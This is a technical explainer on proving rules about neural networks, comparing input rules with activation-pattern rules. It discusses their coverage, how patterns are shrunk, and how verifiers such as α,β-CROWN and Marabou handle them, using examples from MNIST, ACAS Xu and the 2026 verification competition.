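The fall is so steep because the program applies δ to each neuron separately. Suppose that 100 neurons each disagree with the majority on a different 1% of the images. All of them qualify at δ = 0.99, but no image follows the whole pattern. Geng and colleagues define a δ-relaxed pattern as one that at least a share δ of the class follows, and they acknowledge that counting only approximates this. At δ = 0.99, far less than 99% of the class follows the pattern found by counting.

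The best δ depends on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, no pattern existed at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron was in the same state for every image of a class. The method works best when a network has learned to treat a class consistently, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for photographs of dogs.

### Shrinking a pattern

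Counting identifies what the inputs of a class have in common, but the output may not depend on all of it. For the digit 0, the pattern at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 neurons in a network with four layers of 256. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues ask how many of these conditions a proof needs. The rule to prove is that the network assigns the pattern's class to every input that follows the pattern, or at least to every such input within a ball around a reference input. A pattern is minimal if the verifier can prove this rule with it, but freeing any one of its neurons would make the rule false.

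A network can have several minimal patterns. For the input (1, −1), the small network's full pattern is "a on, b off, c on, d off", which guarantees class 1. If we try to free the neurons in the order c, d, a, b, we can free c and d, because a and b alone guarantee class 1. We have to keep both a and b, because freeing a would allow the counterexample (−1, −1) and freeing b would allow (4, 3). This leaves "a on, b off". If we try the order a, b, c, d instead, we can free every neuron except c, which leaves "c on". Both patterns are minimal, though the second has fewer conditions. They also apply to different sets of inputs, since (1, 0) follows only "c on".

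As with input features, the order in which the program tries to free the neurons in a layer can change which minimal pattern it finds. If either of two neurons is enough to guarantee the class, the program keeps whichever it tries to free last. Every order leads to a minimal pattern, and in that sense Gopinath and colleagues were right when they wrote in 2019 that the order within a layer "does not matter". But it would be a mistake to read a minimal pattern as the list of neurons responsible for a class, because another order might have produced a list with few neurons in common.

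Geng and colleagues test three ways of shrinking a pattern.

Trying to remove neurons from a pattern one at a time is the deletion method from abductive explanations, applied to neurons instead of input features. For a pattern of n neurons, it takes n verifier calls, whereas an exhaustive search for the smallest pattern can take 2ⁿ − 1.

**Random groups.** The program keeps each remaining neuron with probability θ and frees all the others at once. If the proof succeeds, the freed neurons stay free, and if it fails, the program draws another sample. A sample contains all s neurons of a minimal pattern with probability θˢ, which is about one in two billion for s = 31 and θ = 0.5. Setting θ = e^(−1/s) makes this probability 1/e, about 37%, for any s. Since s is unknown beforehand, the program lowers θ after a success and raises it after a failure.

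**Adversarial examples.** An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The pattern has to exclude every such input, so it must keep at least one neuron whose required state differs from its state on that input. If several neurons differ, the example doesn't determine which of them are needed, so the program keeps them all. Suppose the small network misclassifies (4, 3). This input switches a, b and d on and c off, so it differs from the full pattern in b, c and d. The program would keep those three and free a. Choosing neurons this way requires no verifier calls, but confirming that the resulting pattern guarantees the class still does.

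The table gives results for one class from each of two datasets. The breast-cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons. Percentages are shares of the starting pattern.

| Method | Breast cancer: neurons kept | Verifier calls | Digit 0: neurons kept | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern, from counting | 102 | 1 | 751 | 1 |
| One neuron at a time | 31 (30%) | 102 | 480 (64%) | 751 |
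| Random groups | 42 (41%) | 47 | 532 (71%) | 33 |
| Adversarial examples | 61 (60%) | 1 | 618 (82%) | 15 |

Geng and colleagues report the number of calls, not the running time, and limit each call to five minutes. For the digit 0, the calls could therefore take up to 63 hours when the program frees one neuron at a time, just under three hours with random groups, and an hour and a quarter with adversarial examples. If a call timed out, the program kept the neuron, so even the slowest method may have kept neurons that the proof doesn't need.

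Random groups look like the best compromise for the digits, keeping about 11% more neurons than the slowest method while needing only 4% as many calls. The advantage is much smaller on the breast-cancer data, where they kept 35% more neurons and needed almost half as many calls. The random-group method also does not check that the final pattern is minimal.

The estimate from adversarial examples is less reliable than the term "upper bound" suggests. An upper bound should include every neuron that appears in any minimal pattern, but on the breast-cancer data the estimate included only 25 of the 31 neurons found by the slowest method. A limited set of adversarial examples can easily miss a neuron that matters. However, the method also works on networks that no verifier can handle. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers studied, it shrank the starting pattern only slightly,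 keeping between 82% and 96% of it depending on the class. Nobody has proved that the resulting patterns guarantee anything.

### One layer or several

The trees of Gopinath and colleagues use neurons from one layer, while the patterns of Geng and colleagues can include neurons from every layer. However, a tree can represent several alternatives within a class. Suppose that half of the 7s in a dataset have a crossbar, and that some neurons are on only for those. Counting would leave these neurons unconstrained, because they are on for only half of the class. A tree could put the two styles in separate leaves and produce a rule for each. But the trees produce hundreds or thousands of rules per class instead of one.

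A pattern that spans layers can also turn into an input rule when it includes every earlier neuron that feeds into each neuron it lists. The states of the earlier neurons then determine which linear function of the input each later neuron receives, so each on/off condition becomes a linear inequality over the input. In the small network, "a on, b off" becomes x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Adding "c on" changes nothing, because c receives 0.5(x1 − x2), which is already positive.

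Gopinath and colleagues used this fact to find input rules in 2019. Their program starts with a rule that fixes the state of every neuron to its state on one input. It removes these constraints a layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until the rule no longer holds. It then restores the constraints on the last layer it removed and tries removing them one neuron at a time. The program calls the verifier at most once per layer plus once per neuron in the widest layer, which is 20 calls for a network with ten layers of ten neurons.

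By contrast, the one-layer pattern "c on" doesn't determine whether b is on. It covers both the region where b is off, given by the two inequalities above, and a region where b is on, given by x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 < 3x1/7. With k neurons in the earlier layers, a one-layer pattern can combine up to 2ᵏ such regions, so it can apply to many more inputs than an input rule but is hard to write out in terms of the input.

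### Access to the network, and keeping it fixed

An anchor can be found from the network's outputs alone, but mining a hidden-layer rule requires the neuron values, and proving it requires the weights as well. For most commercial models, only the developer has the neuron values or the weights.

A hidden-layer rule is also specific to one set of weights. Suppose we swap neurons c and d in the small network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. Every output stays the same, so every input rule remains true or false as before. But the neuron in c's position now computes what d did, so "if c is on, then class 1" is now false. If we retrain the network from a different random starting point, we have no reason to expect any neuron's role to end up in the same position.

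Rules that use activation thresholds are easier to invalidate than rules that use only on/off states. If we multiply the weights going into a by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the network's outputs don't change, and a is on for exactly the same inputs as before. But a's values are ten times larger, so the rule "if a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 2, then class 1" becomes false. For the input (0.6, 0.4), a rises from 0.2 to 2 and b is 1, so the rule now applies, but the network outputs a tie.

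After a short round of further training, most neurons may do roughly what they did before, and many rules over their activations may still hold. But any change to the weights requires testing or proving the rules again. Input rules need this too, but a condition on distance or speed keeps its meaning when the network changes.

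## How many inputs each kind of rule covers

Hidden-layer rules usually cover far more inputs than input rules because the two kinds of precondition define regions of different shapes in the input space.

### One convex region, or several joined together

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The inputs that satisfy a linear inequality, such as x1 − x2 > 0, form a convex region, and so do the inputs that satisfy several linear inequalities at once. Gopinath and colleagues proved in 2019 that a pattern describes a region of this kind if, for each neuron it lists, it also lists every earlier neuron that feeds into that one. The proof works through the network from the input onwards:

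1. A first-layer neuron computes a sum z, which is a linear function of the inputs. Listing the neuron as on requires z > 0, and listing it as off requires z ≤ 0. Either way, the pattern gains one linear inequality over the inputs.
2. The state of the neuron also settles its output, which is z if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Both are linear functions of the inputs.
3. A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. These are now all linear functions of the inputs, so the new sum is linear too, and the neuron's state adds one more linear inequality.
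4. The same argument works for every later layer. A pattern that lists n neurons therefore amounts to n linear inequalities over the inputs, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form one convex region.

Step 3 fails if the pattern leaves a first-layer neuron free, because that neuron then outputs max(0, z), which bends at z = 0 and so isn't linear.

A pattern on one deeper layer does not specify the states of neurons in earlier layers. Each input that follows the pattern also follows exactly one longer pattern that specifies those states too. Each longer pattern describes one convex region of inputs, which may be empty, and the original pattern covers the union of these regions. If the hidden-layer rule is true, each longer pattern also gives a true input rule, because adding conditions to a true rule cannot make it false.

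The small network shows how much the extra regions can add. Its biases are all zero, so doubling both inputs doubles the value of every neuron and leaves every on/off state unchanged. Only the direction of the input from the origin matters, which means we can measure coverage in degrees. The four combinations of states for a and b take up 90 degrees each:

| a | b | Where "c on, d off" holds |
|---|---|---|
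| on | off | All 90 degrees |
| on | on | About 68 degrees, where x2 < 3x1/7 |
| off | on | Nowhere |
| off | off | Nowhere |

The pattern "a on, b off" therefore covers a quarter of all directions. The pattern "c on, d off" covers the same quarter plus part of the region where a and b are both on, for a total of about 158 degrees, or 44%.

These two pieces lie side by side and form a single wedge narrower than 180 degrees, so their union is convex. The union of the pieces for a pattern is not always convex. The pattern "c off, d off", for which the two classes tie, holds at (−1, 0) and at (2, 1). Halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), a is 0 and b is 1, so d is on and the pattern fails. The region where the pattern holds is therefore not convex, and no list of linear inequalities over x1 and x2 that must all hold can describe it.

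### How far a pattern unfolds in real networks

Gopinath and colleagues mined a "clear of conflict" pattern from the fifth of six hidden layers in an ACAS Xu network. The pattern covers 109,417 (28%) of the 384,221 inputs they had collected. The four earlier layers contain 200 neurons, so the pattern could in principle expand into 2^200 longer ones. The team expanded only the part that covers 5,532 of the collected inputs. This produced 3,600 separate input rules, about one for every 1.5 inputs, and the verifier proved all of them.

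The rest of the pattern may divide differently, because the 5,532 inputs do not look like a random sample. Their number equals the total that follow the pattern in two regions where the team was checking safety rules (5,276 and 256).

The figure of 109,417 is for the pattern as the decision tree produced it, which the verifier could not prove. It could prove the pattern only after two rounds of strengthening, and the resulting rule fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Adding conditions can only reduce the number of inputs that follow a pattern, and the paper gives no count for the strengthened one.

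Input rules also usually cover far fewer images than hidden-layer rules on a small digit network with ten layers of ten neurons. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input rules for it, and half of them apply to 19 or fewer of the 60,000 training images. Five rules that each use a single later layer apply to between 3,075 and 5,333 images, when each digit has about 6,000. Part of the difference comes from the search methods, because the program grew each input rule from one image, whereas the decision trees used to find the later-layer rules favour patterns that many images share. An input rule can still cover many images, and the widest, for the digit 6, applies to 3,904.

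Some evidence suggests that a few convex regions can cover most inputs when the network is small. In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) counted the regions in networks that multiply a few numbers between 0.5 and 2. The networks had far fewer regions than possible on/off combinations of their neurons. In some networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70% of 10,000 random inputs. But the number of regions still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so these results are only weak evidence that a few regions would cover most inputs in a network with hundreds of neurons.

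### Balls and patterns on handwritten digits

Most verification work uses balls, but balls around known images cover almost no new ones. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Two handwritten 1s can look alike and still be close to the maximum distance of 1 apart, because the stroke of one crosses a pixel that is black in the other. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. Even the closest pairs were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition.

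A faster verifier would not solve this problem. In one example from Geng and colleagues (2024), the training image nearest to a handwritten 1 is another 1 at a distance of 0.53, but an altered image that the network misclassifies is only 0.2 away. Any ball centred on the first 1 and large enough to include the second also contains the misclassified image, so the rule over that ball is false. Geng and colleagues report that balls with a radius of 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images.

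Regions around an input can be larger than the usual balls. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) describes a program that repeatedly queries a verifier for the inputs closest to the decision boundary, then expands the region in directions where it stays robust. Its regions were 5.1 times larger than those from earlier methods. But a region that includes a second handwritten 1 would have to reach about ten times as far as 0.05 in at least one pixel and still exclude every misclassified image nearby.

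Coverage isn't an entirely fair standard for balls, because people usually prove a rule over a ball to find out whether one particular input is stable, and they can centre a new ball on any other input. Low coverage matters when someone wants a proof made in advance to apply to inputs that arrive later.

Activation patterns cover many more inputs than rules stated over the inputs themselves. With the agreement threshold δ set to 0.99, the pattern that Geng and colleagues mined for the digit 1 covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Coverage for the other digits ranges from 71% for the 8 to 82% for the 9, and all ten patterns together cover about 78% of the test set.

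These percentages count the images that follow a pattern, whether or not anyone has proved the rule. The paper reports a full proof only for the digit 1, where the verifier showed that no image in the input space can follow the pattern and be classified as any other digit. The proved rule therefore covers 959 images, just under 10% of the test set.

Setting δ to 1 gives wider patterns, which cover 97% of the test images, but at most one of the ten resulting rules can be true. Geng and colleagues found that for any two digits they could construct an input that follows both digits' patterns. The network assigns such an input to at most one of the two digits, so at least one of the two rules is false.

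### Wider patterns from fewer neurons

Removing neurons that a proof does not need also widens a pattern, without making the rule false. In their 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues report the share of test images that follow the patterns for three digits before and after shrinking:

| Digit | Pattern from counting | After freeing neurons one at a time | After freeing random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
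| 0 | 71.5% | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 70.1% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 97.5% | 93.6% |

On the breast-cancer data, freeing neurons one at a time raised coverage from about 81% to 95% for one class and from 80% to 94% for the other.

The coverage on digits looks excellent, but the paper does not state whether its proofs apply to every input that follows the pattern or only to those in a ball around a reference image. If the proofs hold only inside balls, most of the 98.8% of images that follow the pattern for 0 lie outside the proved region. The starting coverage for the digit 1 is also puzzling, because it is 70% of test images here and 84% in the earlier paper, although both use the same network layout and δ. The appendix gives results for the other seven digits, but it largely repeats the numbers for these three, so I would not rely on it.

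Geng and colleagues also estimate that shrinking the digit patterns made the region they cover up to 10^9 times larger in volume. But a box with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, becomes a billion times larger when each side grows by only 2.7%, so the share of unseen images the patterns cover is a much more useful measure.

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which makes it possible to draw the region that a rule should ideally cover. Geng and colleagues took a head-on encounter and measured how much of the "weak left" region each precondition covers:

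| Precondition | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

The fair comparison is between the 4% of the region that the balls cover and the 8% to 11% that the first two sets of patterns cover, because both start from the same three points. The patterns that reach 26% and 32% use points from the whole region, and more balls would also have covered more of it. Even the widest pattern misses about two-thirds of the region, which has an irregular shape.

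### Patterns that exclude the counterexamples

A rule can require both that an input lies in a ball and that it follows a pattern. Geng and colleagues tried this for an image of a 1, with a radius of 0.2, and asked the verifier about each of the other nine digits in turn:

| Precondition | Proved impossible | Counterexample found | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | None | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
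| Ball and pattern, δ = 1 | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Ball and pattern, δ = 0.99 | All nine | None | None |

Geng and colleagues then took seven MNIST inputs from the 2021 competition that were known not to be robust, because a misclassified image had already been found in the ball around each one. After they added the patterns at δ = 0.99, the verifier proved the rule for all seven inputs at a radius of 0.05 and for six of them at 0.3. They say that these inputs became robust.

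The main objection is that the network has not changed and still misclassifies those images in the ball. They no longer count as counterexamples only because they don't follow the pattern, so the rule does not apply to them.

In an extreme case from the small network, the input (1, 0.4) belongs to class 1, but the ball of radius 0.2 around it contains (0.8, 0.6), which belongs to class 2. Adding the condition "c on" makes the rule true, because c is off at (0.8, 0.6). The rule would then hold for a ball of any size, since the network puts every input with c on in class 1. The digit patterns are not this trivial, and it takes real work to prove that the network classifies every input that follows one as a 1, but they exclude counterexamples in the same way.

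Geng and colleagues reply that they look at the activation pattern first because a large ball contains both "garbage and good images". They consider the absence of counterexamples a strong indication of robustness, "albeit limited to a given activation pattern". If the verifier finds a counterexample that follows the pattern, it may be a good image that reveals a fault in the network, or garbage that helps to refine the pattern.

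This reply seems reasonable at a radius of 0.3, where the ball contains many images that are mostly noise. It is much weaker at 0.05, because a change that small leaves the digit easy to recognise, and a robustness check should find any misclassified image in the ball. The combined rule is still true, and it could be useful to someone who can check the pattern on each new image. But it does not show that the network is robust around this input, because an attacker can choose an image that does not follow the pattern.

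The results on CIFAR-10 raise the same difficulty. Geng and colleagues again chose seven inputs with known counterexamples, but tested each against only one other class. The table shows how many of the seven rules the verifier proved:

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Proofs get easier at lower δ because the region shrinks. On MNIST, the patterns at δ = 0.90 cover only 8% of test images. The paper gives no coverage for the CIFAR-10 patterns, so the three successes at the largest radius may apply to regions that contain almost no photographs. Geng and colleagues point out that multiplying the radius by ten makes the input space 10^3072 times bigger. That figure is for whole balls, but the proofs cover only the parts of the balls that follow the patterns.

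### Choosing the layer

Rules over the layer next to the output have the highest coverage, but they can explain little. In the small network, "c on" holds for every input in class 1 and for no others, so its recall is 100%. But the score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c, so the rule means little more than that the network picks class 1 when the number in favour of class 1 is positive. The rule "if a is on and b is off, then class 1" covers only 57% of the directions in class 1, but it picks out a specific kind of input, with x1 − x2 positive and x1 + x2 not positive.

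The Prophecy rule for the digit 5, whose conditions are on the last layer, probably has the same weakness. At the extreme, the rule "if the score for class 1 is highest, then class 1" covers every input the network assigns to that class and is true by definition. Unfolding it into input rules would join every region where the network outputs class 1, however different the reasons. Gopinath and colleagues recommend choosing the layer to suit the application.

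Moving one layer deeper does not always widen the rules. For the ACAS Xu network, their appendix gives the number of inputs that follow the widest pattern at each layer:

| Layer | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,384 | 265 | 148 | 311 | 437 |
| 2 | 51,709 | 497 | 571 | 1,262 | 1,410 |
| 3 | 26,134 | 210 | 134 | 945 | 552 |
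| 4 | 25,489 | 732 | 745 | 1,424 | 2,138 |
| 5 | 109,147 | 120 | 1,324 | 2,097 | 2,133 |

(Two of the figures for "clear of conflict" differ slightly from those in the body of the paper, which are 51,704 and 109,417.)

For four of the five advisories, the best pattern covers many more inputs at layer 5 than at layer 1, but coverage drops at layer 3 for all of them, and "weak left" has its lowest coverage at layer 5. A layer's position is only a rough guide to coverage, so it makes sense to mine several layers and compare. The layer matters less for a whole set of rules than for a single rule. At each of the first four layers, the "clear of conflict" patterns together cover between 208,000 and 250,000 inputs, although the number of patterns varies from 1,554 to 3,923.

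The digit rules that Gopinath and colleagues mined with Prophecy in 2025 fit the general trend. An on/off rule for the digit 2, from a layer of 32 neurons, applies to 18% of the relevant test images. A threshold rule for the digit 5, from the final layer of ten neurons, applies to 78%. The rules also differ in digit and form, so the layer may not account for the whole difference in coverage.

For some purposes, rules from an earlier layer are better even if they are less reliable. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used patterns to save computation on a larger digit network. If an image matched a pattern, the program returned the predicted digit at once and skipped the remaining layers. Patterns from the first pooling layer, which condenses the output of earlier layers, cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Patterns from the second pooling layer reduced accuracy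 less but also saved less time, because fewer layers were left to skip.

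## Proving a rule at each level

A rule that covers many inputs is useful as a guarantee only if someone can prove it. A hidden-layer rule gives the verifier facts about neurons that an input rule doesn't, but it puts no direct limits on the input. These differences affect what the verifier has to search for and how long the search takes.

### The verifier's query

For an input rule, the verifier looks for a counterexample, an input x where Pre(x) holds and Post(N(x)) fails. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the postcondition as f(N(x)) > 0. If the network should pick class k, then f is the score of class k minus the highest score of any other class. I'll call this difference the margin. In the small network with neurons a, b, c and d, the margin of class 1 is y1 − y2 = 2(c − d). The verifier doesn't have to compute the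 smallest possible margin exactly, because any positive lower bound on it proves the rule.

For a hidden-layer rule with precondition σ, a counterexample x has to meet three conditions:

- x is a permitted input.
- The neuron values that x produces satisfy σ.
- The margin is zero or negative.

The first condition can decide whether the rule is true. In the small network, the rule "if a > 0.6, then class 1" is true if both inputs have to lie between 0 and 1, but false if they can be any numbers. For example, the input (1.305, 0.695) gives a = 0.61 and b = 2, which leaves c and d off, so the classes tie.

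Some verifiers accept conditions only on inputs and outputs. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues had to modify Reluplex to constrain hidden neurons. Another option is to copy the hidden neurons' values to the output layer. LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, does this with inputs because its postcondition depends on them as well as on the output. With the hidden values copied, the verifier can look for an input whose extra outputs satisfy σ and whose class is wrong.

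### Bounds and case splits

The best tools in the 2026 competition propagate bounds through the network and split the problem into cases according to the states of neurons.

Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If a ReLU neuron's sum can't cross zero, the neuron is stable, meaning that it is always on or always off for the inputs under consideration. For the rule "if a > 0.6, then class 1", with both inputs between 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

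1. The precondition and the input ranges put a between 0.6 and 1, and b between 0 and 2.
2. The sum for d is −0.5a + 0.1b, which lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so d is always off.
3. The sum for c is 0.5a − 0.2b, which lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so c could be on or off.
4. If c were off, the classes would tie, so these bounds don't prove the rule.

The verifier can now split on c. If c is on, then c is positive and d is zero, so the network picks class 1. If c is off, then 0.5a − 0.2b ≤ 0. The precondition fixes a as on, and x1 + x2 can't be negative, so a = x1 − x2 and b = x1 + x2. The condition on c becomes 0.3x1 ≤ 0.7x2. Together with x1 − x2 > 0.6, this requires x1 > 1.05, which no permitted input satisfies, so c can't be off and the rule holds.

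The split was necessary only because the range for b was too wide, since b can't reach 2 while a is above 0.6. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, loses less information because it propagates linear expressions rather than plain ranges. In this example, the sum for c is 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which is always above 0.02 under the precondition, and this is enough to prove the rule without a split. An unstable neuron isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. This adds some error, which builds up from layer to layer.

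When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits on an unstable neuron and computes new bounds for each half. It repeats this until it proves a positive margin for every part or finds a counterexample in one. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four hidden neurons. The first lower limit on the margin is −0.166. Linear programming then shows that one neuron is always on, which raises the limit to −0.094. The verifier next splits on another neuron. When that neuron is off, the limit is 0.0001, which is just enough to prove that half. When it is on, the limit is still about −0.094, so that half needs another split.

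The competition results show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, propagates bounds and searches for counterexamples but never splits. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu rules, while the three best tools each proved 139.

With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which reflects the NP-hardness of the problem. If a rule's precondition fixes a neuron as on or off, the verifier has one fewer split to make. It also no longer has to enclose that neuron between lines, which tightens the bounds on later neurons. The "clear of conflict" pattern that Gopinath and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu fixes 48 neurons, leaving at most 252 of the 300 to split on. A threshold such as b ≤ 2 still allows b to be on or off, so it tightens the bounds but doesn't remove a split. The same is true of many conditions on a direction.

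A rule can still be true when the lower limit on its smallest margin is negative, because the bounds may be loose. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also computes an upper limit on the smallest margin. Its program solves an optimisation problem that represents every ReLU exactly, so each solution corresponds to a real input. If the margin at that input is negative, the input is a counterexample and the program can stop.

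### Analysing only the later layers

One possible shortcut for proving a hidden-layer rule is to ignore the layers before it and treat the neuron values at that layer as the inputs of a smaller network. For the ACAS Xu pattern in layer 5, this would leave only 52 neurons to split on, two in layer 5 and 50 in layer 6.

A proof by this shortcut is valid because the verifier checks all the neuron values that permitted inputs can produce. But it also checks unreachable activations, which no permitted input produces, and one of these can violate a rule that holds for every permitted input.

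This happens with "if a > 0.6, then class 1". Suppose the verifier is given only the later layers and the fact that b lies between 0 and 2. It can return a = 0.61 and b = 2 as a counterexample, because c and d are then both off. But as calculated above, these values require x1 = 1.305, which is not permitted.

The missing fact is that a and b can't both be large. Their sum is 2x1 when a is on and x1 + x2 when a is off, so a + b ≤ 2 for every permitted input. Adding this relation restores the proof. If a > 0.6, then b < 1.4. The sum for c is then above 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02 and the sum for d is below −0.3 + 0.14 = −0.16, so c is on, d is off, and the network picks class 1.

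The reachable pairs (a, b) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), with half the area of the box given by their separate ranges. Using the box alone, the verifier can prove "if a > t, then class 1" only for t of at least 0.8. The extra relation lets it prove the rule for any t down to 4/7 (about 0.57), below which the rule is false.

On/off rules can fail in the same way. "If c is on, then class 1" is true, but a verifier given only the last layer must allow for c = 0.1 and d = 0.2, which would give class 2. It needs the second layer's weights to prove that c and d are never on together.

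In a deep network, nobody can write down such relations by inspection, and each one needs its own proof about the earlier layers. Checking whether an input can produce a suspicious activation also means searching those layers. The shortcut is therefore worth trying first, but when it fails, much of the work it skipped still has to be done.

One of the competition's language benchmarks, safeNLP, applies this shortcut to a larger system. A language model turns a sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one of which is meant to detect users asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing all their vectors. The verifier has to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every vector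 in the box.

This is an input rule for the classifier but a hidden-layer rule for the whole system, and the proof leaves out the language model. The box can contain vectors that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. The proof covers a new paraphrase only if its vector falls inside the box, and checking that requires running the language model on the paraphrase.

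### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

A hidden-layer rule can also help to prove an input rule. To prove that A implies B, where A is a condition on the inputs and B a property of the output, Gopinath and colleagues look for a pattern σ at a hidden layer and prove two statements:

- A implies σ, which involves only the layers up to σ.
- σ implies B, which they can reuse for any other input rule with the same postcondition.

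The proof of the range rule in the small network already had this form. The ranges gave a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 0.5, and any such values give class 1. A suitable σ is hard to find. The pattern "a on, b off" is too narrow because the rule covers the input (1, −0.5), which switches b on. The pattern "a on" is too wide because some inputs that follow it are in class 2.

Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on three rules for one ACAS Xu network, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". One rule is for a distant and much slower intruder. The other two are for an intruder flying in nearly the opposite direction, one with wide ranges for distance and speed and the other with narrow ranges. The same layer 5 pattern was best for all three rules.

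| Rule | Direct proof with Reluplex | With the layer 5 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Opposite direction, wide ranges | No answer after 12 hours | Parallel jobs, the longest 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Opposite direction, narrow ranges | 5 hours | Parallel jobs, the longest 1 hour 30 minutes |

The two-part proof worked as intended only for the first rule. All 195 collected inputs that satisfied A also followed the pattern. The team used the strengthened version of the pattern, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Proving that the pattern implies the advisory took five minutes, and proving that A implies the pattern took two. Mining the patterns for all six layers took about another four and a half minutes, but the method was still much faster than the direct proof.

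For the rule with wide ranges, the pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 collected inputs that satisfied A, and for the rule with narrow ranges, 256 of 441. A therefore did not imply the pattern, so the team used the pattern to divide up the input space. For each collected input that followed the pattern, they recorded the state of every neuron up to layer 5. Each set of states describes one convex region of inputs. They proved the advisory in the part of A inside each region, running these jobs in parallel. This took an hour for the wide ranges and six minutes for the narrow ones. They then cut the rest of A into pieces and checked those in parallel too. The table gives the time for the longest job in this second stage.

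These parallel times don't include the total work of all the jobs, so they can't be compared with the time for a direct proof. The team proved 3,600 input rules from the same pattern in an average of one minute each, which would take 60 hours one after another. Some of the speedup probably comes from running many small jobs at once, which would also be possible without a pattern. A fairer test would cut A into a similar number of pieces at random and compare the total computing time.

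Verifiers have also improved a lot since 2019. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks directly, within the limit of 116 seconds each. These tasks were different from the three rules, but they came from the same family of networks and included some that originally took Reluplex days. Splitting at a hidden layer might still help with larger networks, but a speed-up over Reluplex is weak evidence for that.

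### Proofs limited to observed values

Prophecy, the rule-mining tool from 2025, can pass its rules to a verifier called Marabou. The verifier receives the whole network, so unreachable activations aren't a problem. Instead, Gopinath and colleagues narrow the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. For each rule, the program makes up to three attempts:

1. It finds the training inputs that satisfy the rule, and records the lowest and highest value of every input feature and of every neuron in the rule's layer. It asks for a proof covering all inputs that stay within these ranges.
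2. If that fails, it fixes the neurons to the values produced by one training input, but keeps the ranges for the input features.
3. If that fails too, it also fixes the input features to those of the same training input.

The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers only one input, and the network is already known to satisfy the rule on that input. A proof from Prophecy therefore means little unless we know which attempt succeeded.

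Even the first attempt doesn't prove the rule as stated. Its ranges, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as an over-approximation, contain all the training images that satisfy the rule but cover only part of the region that the rule's conditions define. They also restrict neurons that the rule leaves free. If a new image satisfies the rule but pushes one of those neurons slightly above its highest recorded value, the proof doesn't cover it.

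The verifier proved the threshold rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule, which 4,332 training images satisfy, sets conditions on the final layer of ten neurons. It only requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6, and it allows neuron 9 to be as high as 2,664. If these neurons are the scores for the ten digits, the thresholds alone don't prove the rule, because they would allow the network to output a 9. The verifier must have ruled this out by using the recorded ranges, the earlier layers or both.

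The on/off rule for the digit 2 was harder to prove. The verifier checks each rival digit in a separate query. It showed that the network can't choose any of the digits 4 to 9 over 2 within the recorded ranges, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. This partial result could still help someone who only needs to exclude particular mistakes.

The postcondition of the mined rule was that the network correctly recognises a 2. A verifier can't prove this, because it has no access to an image's true label. It can prove only that the network outputs a 2, so an image of a 7 that the network labels as a 2 would not count as a counterexample.

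### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the largest networks have only a few inputs that can vary:

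| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528, depending on the task |

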